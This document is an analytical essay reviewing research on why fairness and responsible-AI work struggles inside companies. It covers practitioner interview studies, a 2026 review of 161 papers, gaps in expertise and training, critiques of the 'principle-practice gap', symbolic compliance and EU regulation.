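There is a good case for these tactics because practitioners usually cannot change their company's incentives, and waiting for those incentives to change would leave today's users with no evaluation. A rough measurement might also break the funding cycle described in the 2022 study by giving leaders their first evidence of a gap. Smith defends such incremental progress and argues that the field needs both practical compromises and more ambitious attempts to change the system.

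But some of the compromises closely resemble practices that Madaio and his co-authors criticized in 2022, when they warned about choosing groups by market value and reacting to bad publicity. *Pragmatic Fairness*, which Madaio also co-authored, treats similar choices as workable ways to get leaders' support. This is not quite a contradiction, since someone can recommend a tactic and still dislike the conditions that make it necessary. Smith acknowledges that reacting to complaints means somebody has to be harmed first, and that simplified metrics and mock user accounts could make harm worse.

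Deng and colleagues likewise regarded piggybacking as a starting point. They drew on research into environmental work in companies, where attaching a cause to existing programmes helped it survive, but it could thrive only if the company's culture changed.

I think most of these tactics accommodate the organization, although a few change it slightly. The fairness questions on the privacy form changed it most, because product teams had to answer them whether or not an advocate was present. But the data scientist did not say that a bad answer could delay a launch. The limit on lost engagement changes the organization much less. A team can improve fairness only within that limit, and if it finds a serious problem whose fix would exceed it, the team still has to ask someone else for permission.

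## How later research supports, updates and challenges the argument

Madaio's studies are small and mostly involve volunteers, so it matters whether other researchers found the same obstacles elsewhere. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations. The researchers worked for Accenture, Spotify and the non-profit Partnership on AI. They cited the checklist study when discussing misaligned incentives. However, they interviewed their participants in late 2019, before that study came out, so the participants were not repeating its conclusions.

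Eleven of the 26 participants did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Most saw a mismatch between their own incentives and their organization's stated mission. Organizations usually acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, so some participants asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

Most participants also lacked metrics for the effect of their work. This is a different problem from lacking a fairness metric, because a team might show that it had cut a gap between two groups from ten points to three and still have nothing to report to a company that measures success by clicks, new users and revenue. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards, but it is hard to get credit for preventing a harm.

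Rakova and colleagues then presented early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could change. The workshop produced four recommendations. Companies should let people at several levels veto an AI system, coordinate internal and outside pressure, and build better channels between staff and leaders. They should also plan these changes together because, for example, employees are unlikely to speak freely at a town hall meeting without whistleblower protection.

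Several groups at the workshop wanted a decision to stop to be final, whatever the business reasons for continuing. This veto goes further than the 2020 checklist, where the advice for a team with a serious problem is to consider stopping. But the participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, and nobody tested their proposals in a real company.

### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. They searched research databases and followed citations to find 161 peer-reviewed studies that collected data from industry practitioners. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025 and cover privacy, transparency and safety as well as fairness.

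More than 120 of these papers mentioned that companies often gave RAI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said they had too few staff and too little time, and that leaders resisted the work when it might delay a launch. Startups had more trouble than large companies because they were struggling to survive and had no dedicated RAI teams. This is good evidence that the complaints in Madaio's studies are common.

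The review also shows how fairness work has changed since 2020, when it depended heavily on individual advocates. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, internal review boards, standard documentation and routine fairness tests. Practitioners in the later studies were more likely to be using toolkits at work, rather than encountering them for the first time in a research session. For some, good documentation counted towards their key performance indicators, which is close to what participants in the checklist study had wanted.

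It is harder to say how much has changed, because most comparisons are between different people in different studies. One researcher did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

The 2024 checklist study provides little evidence of how many teams were using fairness checklists, because most participants had never used the checklist and customized it only at the researchers' request. It therefore does not support the "notable shift" that Deng and colleagues describe between the 2020 and 2024 studies, from teams that rarely used fairness checklists to practitioners who customize them and fit them into their workflows.

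The newer studies still report that RAI teams are understaffed and their jobs insecure. Companies can evidently create formal roles without giving the people in them enough time or money. So the review weakens the claim that fairness work depends on volunteers, but not the claim that companies give it low priority.

### Lack of expertise as a rival explanation

The main rival explanation is that practitioners do not know enough. More than 120 of the 161 papers also found that practitioners, even those assigned to responsible AI work, often lacked the expertise to do it well. If this is the main obstacle, giving people more time and authority may not improve their work.

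Some of the mistakes do seem to come from a lack of knowledge. In one study, practitioners tried to make a model fair by removing data about sex. This often fails because other data, such as a person's job history, can reveal much of the same information. If the team deletes the data altogether, it also can no longer compare results for men and women.

Other practitioners did not understand how common metrics differ. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 30 of 100 in another, and a hiring model selects half of the qualified applicants from each group and nobody else. It selects 30 people from the first group and 15 from the second. Equal opportunity compares the selection rates of qualified applicants, which are the same for both groups. Disparate impact compares the selection rates of all applicants, which differ by a ratio of two to one. An engineer who does not know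 the difference between these metrics cannot tell whether the model has a problem, and a later deadline will help only if the engineer uses the time to learn it.

Counting papers cannot settle which obstacle matters more. If more than 120 of 161 papers report each one, at least 81 must report both.

Madaio's later work suggests in reply that companies are partly responsible for the lack of expertise. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created responsible AI training, across 16 organizations. Many practitioners had taught themselves from internal documents, books and social media. Some worried about whether these sources were reliable, and one relied partly on "influencers". A company's own material could also be hard to find, because a newcomer might not know whether to search for "fairness",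 "responsible AI" or "human-centered ML".

The educators thought people learned best in small live classes, especially about social questions such as who might be harmed. But they lacked the budget, time and staff to teach many employees that way, and their employers wanted courses that could reach large numbers of people. "Self-study scales, that's the main asset of it," one said. Another had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour. Some training teams lost members to reorganizations and layoffs.

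These pressures affected what people learned as well as how. Many courses concentrated on calculating fairness metrics, using toolkits or following the company's review process. Checking whether a learner has calculated an error rate correctly is much easier than grading their judgement about a possible harm. One educator taught an exercise on removing gender bias from a language model's data, but worried that learners would conclude they could solve gender bias with "some linear algebra".

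This reply answers only part of the objection. Much of the ignorance begins before people take the job. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning, which found that only 12% of the syllabuses mentioned an ethics-related topic. A bigger budget would not solve all the teaching problems, because educators trained in computer science were often unsure how to teach or assess questions that have no single right answer. The researchers also did not measure what anyone learned, so the study cannot show that longer live courses would have produced better fairness work.

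Still, expertise alone would not be enough, because an engineer could understand every metric and be unable to act on the results if their team lead wouldn't listen. Educators found it hard to teach people how to raise a concern with a manager, and one described the difficulty of learning under a team lead "who just shuts everyone down".

### How strong the evidence is

The agreement among 161 papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many used the same method. Of these studies, 106 included interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while only two ran controlled experiments and three observed people as they worked. More interviews can show that a complaint is widespread, but not what would happen if its cause were removed. Deng and colleagues think the field has documented the problems well enough and should start testing remedies in real workplaces.

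The papers are also not fully independent, because researchers read one another's work and often ask about obstacles that earlier studies reported. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), for example, cites two of Madaio's papers as evidence of organizational barriers. *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), a synthesis of the literature, concludes that technical approaches address only some of the barriers practitioners face. These papers show that the argument is influential, but they don't test it independently.

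The 2026 review has a similar limitation. Five of its nine authors have written papers with Madaio, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. These ties are only a weak reason to doubt the counts, because the 161 papers reviewed extend well beyond the authors' own work. A review by people with different assumptions about what to look for would still be useful.

Most of the research is from Western countries, and only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. One of the few comparisons found that Chinese practitioners were more optimistic than American ones about the social effects of big data, and more inclined to think it would reduce inequality between regions. (The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States. In one place about 80% of the papers include American participants, and in another the figure is 38%.)

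The biggest omission is probably generative AI. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning. The review calls for research on frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems. Findings about a product team in 2020 may not apply to these companies.

Generative AI also spreads the work across several companies. A firm that buys a model often cannot inspect it, and the firm that built it may have no data about the people who use it. If the team behind the invented speech-recognition product had bought its model from a supplier, it could find the gap between its two groups of users but be unable to retrain the model. Better incentives at one company would not solve this. The organizational argument may be even more relevant to generative AI, but it would have to cover contracts between companies as well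 as relations inside them.

### Doubts about the gap between principles and practice

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, challenge an assumption in much responsible AI research that companies have good principles but fall short in practice, and that better tools or processes can bridge the gap. They argue that the gap metaphor misleadingly presents principles and practices as separate and unchanging, with work moving in a straight line from one to the other. In fieldwork with three startups, they found that principles and practices were intertwined and that the companies' values changed over time.

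This fits Madaio's doubts about toolkits, which many people expect to connect principles to practice. It fits less well with a simple version of the organizational argument, in which employees know what fairness requires and only deadlines stop them. A company that works out what it means by fairness while building a product may have no fixed standard to fall short of. But all three startups were revising their principles, which is probably easier for them than for a product team that receives its principles from a distant head office.

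Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. They argue that a person's institution and profession affect which issues they recognize as ethical problems. This extends Madaio's argument, but it also reveals a weakness in interview evidence. Practitioners can tell an interviewer about a fairness test they skipped because of a deadline, but not about one that nobody thought to run.

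Another criticism is that advocates may succeed inside a company only by accepting its idea of what counts as evidence. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder drew on 75 interviews with technologists, including some activists, and found that ethics work gained respect when it looked quantitative or automated, while colleagues often dismissed concerns that came from personal experience. If this is right, making fairness a performance indicator could help employees who have numbers but make it even easier to ignore one who says "this product demeans people like me." Widder wants people who use technical methods to be explicit about what those methods cannot show, but does not reject measurement.

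The interviews also suggest that a formal process may not relieve individual advocates, because a company can make ethics work compulsory and still leave all of it to the person least able to refuse. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out the steps for releasing a product, and her colleagues then left the job to her every time. At companies like hers, those steps often included ethics questionnaires, and many participants regarded such paperwork as a chore.

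A more radical objection is that reform inside companies is the wrong aim, because the leaders who would have to change the incentives benefit from them. Leaders can also reverse a reform. Widder notes that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that ethics staff now worked within product teams. Madaio's studies do not answer this objection, because evidence of what employees want from their leaders cannot show that leaders would provide it without outside pressure.

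### Regulation as an outside incentive

Regulation is one source of such pressure. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often won support for RAI work by pointing to the legal risk of neglecting it, sometimes before a law had taken effect. European practitioners commonly traced their awareness of RAI to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared RAI concerns, but ranked fairness near the top in only two. The law may explain privacy's high ranking, though privacy may also be easier to define.

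The EU's Digital Services Act deals with fairness more directly. As Yan and colleagues explain, it authorizes yearly assessments of online platforms, including their recommender systems, for problems such as unfairness and illegal content. Where no law requires a fairness assessment, a company may avoid one because evidence of unfairness could increase its legal liability. The Act could correct this incentive, but it does not apply to recommender systems in the United States.

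A company can complete an assessment and still leave the product unchanged. Researchers use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a law on paper without changing what a company does. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that American companies responded to anti-discrimination law in this way. They created human resources procedures that courts treated as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices had not changed. Something similar may be happening with AI. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely assigned anyone qualified to do it.

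It is unclear whether stricter wording would help. Edelman's research suggests that vague laws encourage symbolic compliance, because companies can decide what complying means. But Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy in which broad laws gave internal privacy specialists more power, since companies had to rely on their judgement. The difference may depend on whether the specialists can refuse to approve a product.

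Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Under such a rule, the company behind the speech-recognition product would have to report the two failure rates and have someone with authority explain why it launched the product anyway. An employee who knew that the explanation was false would need legal protection to say so.
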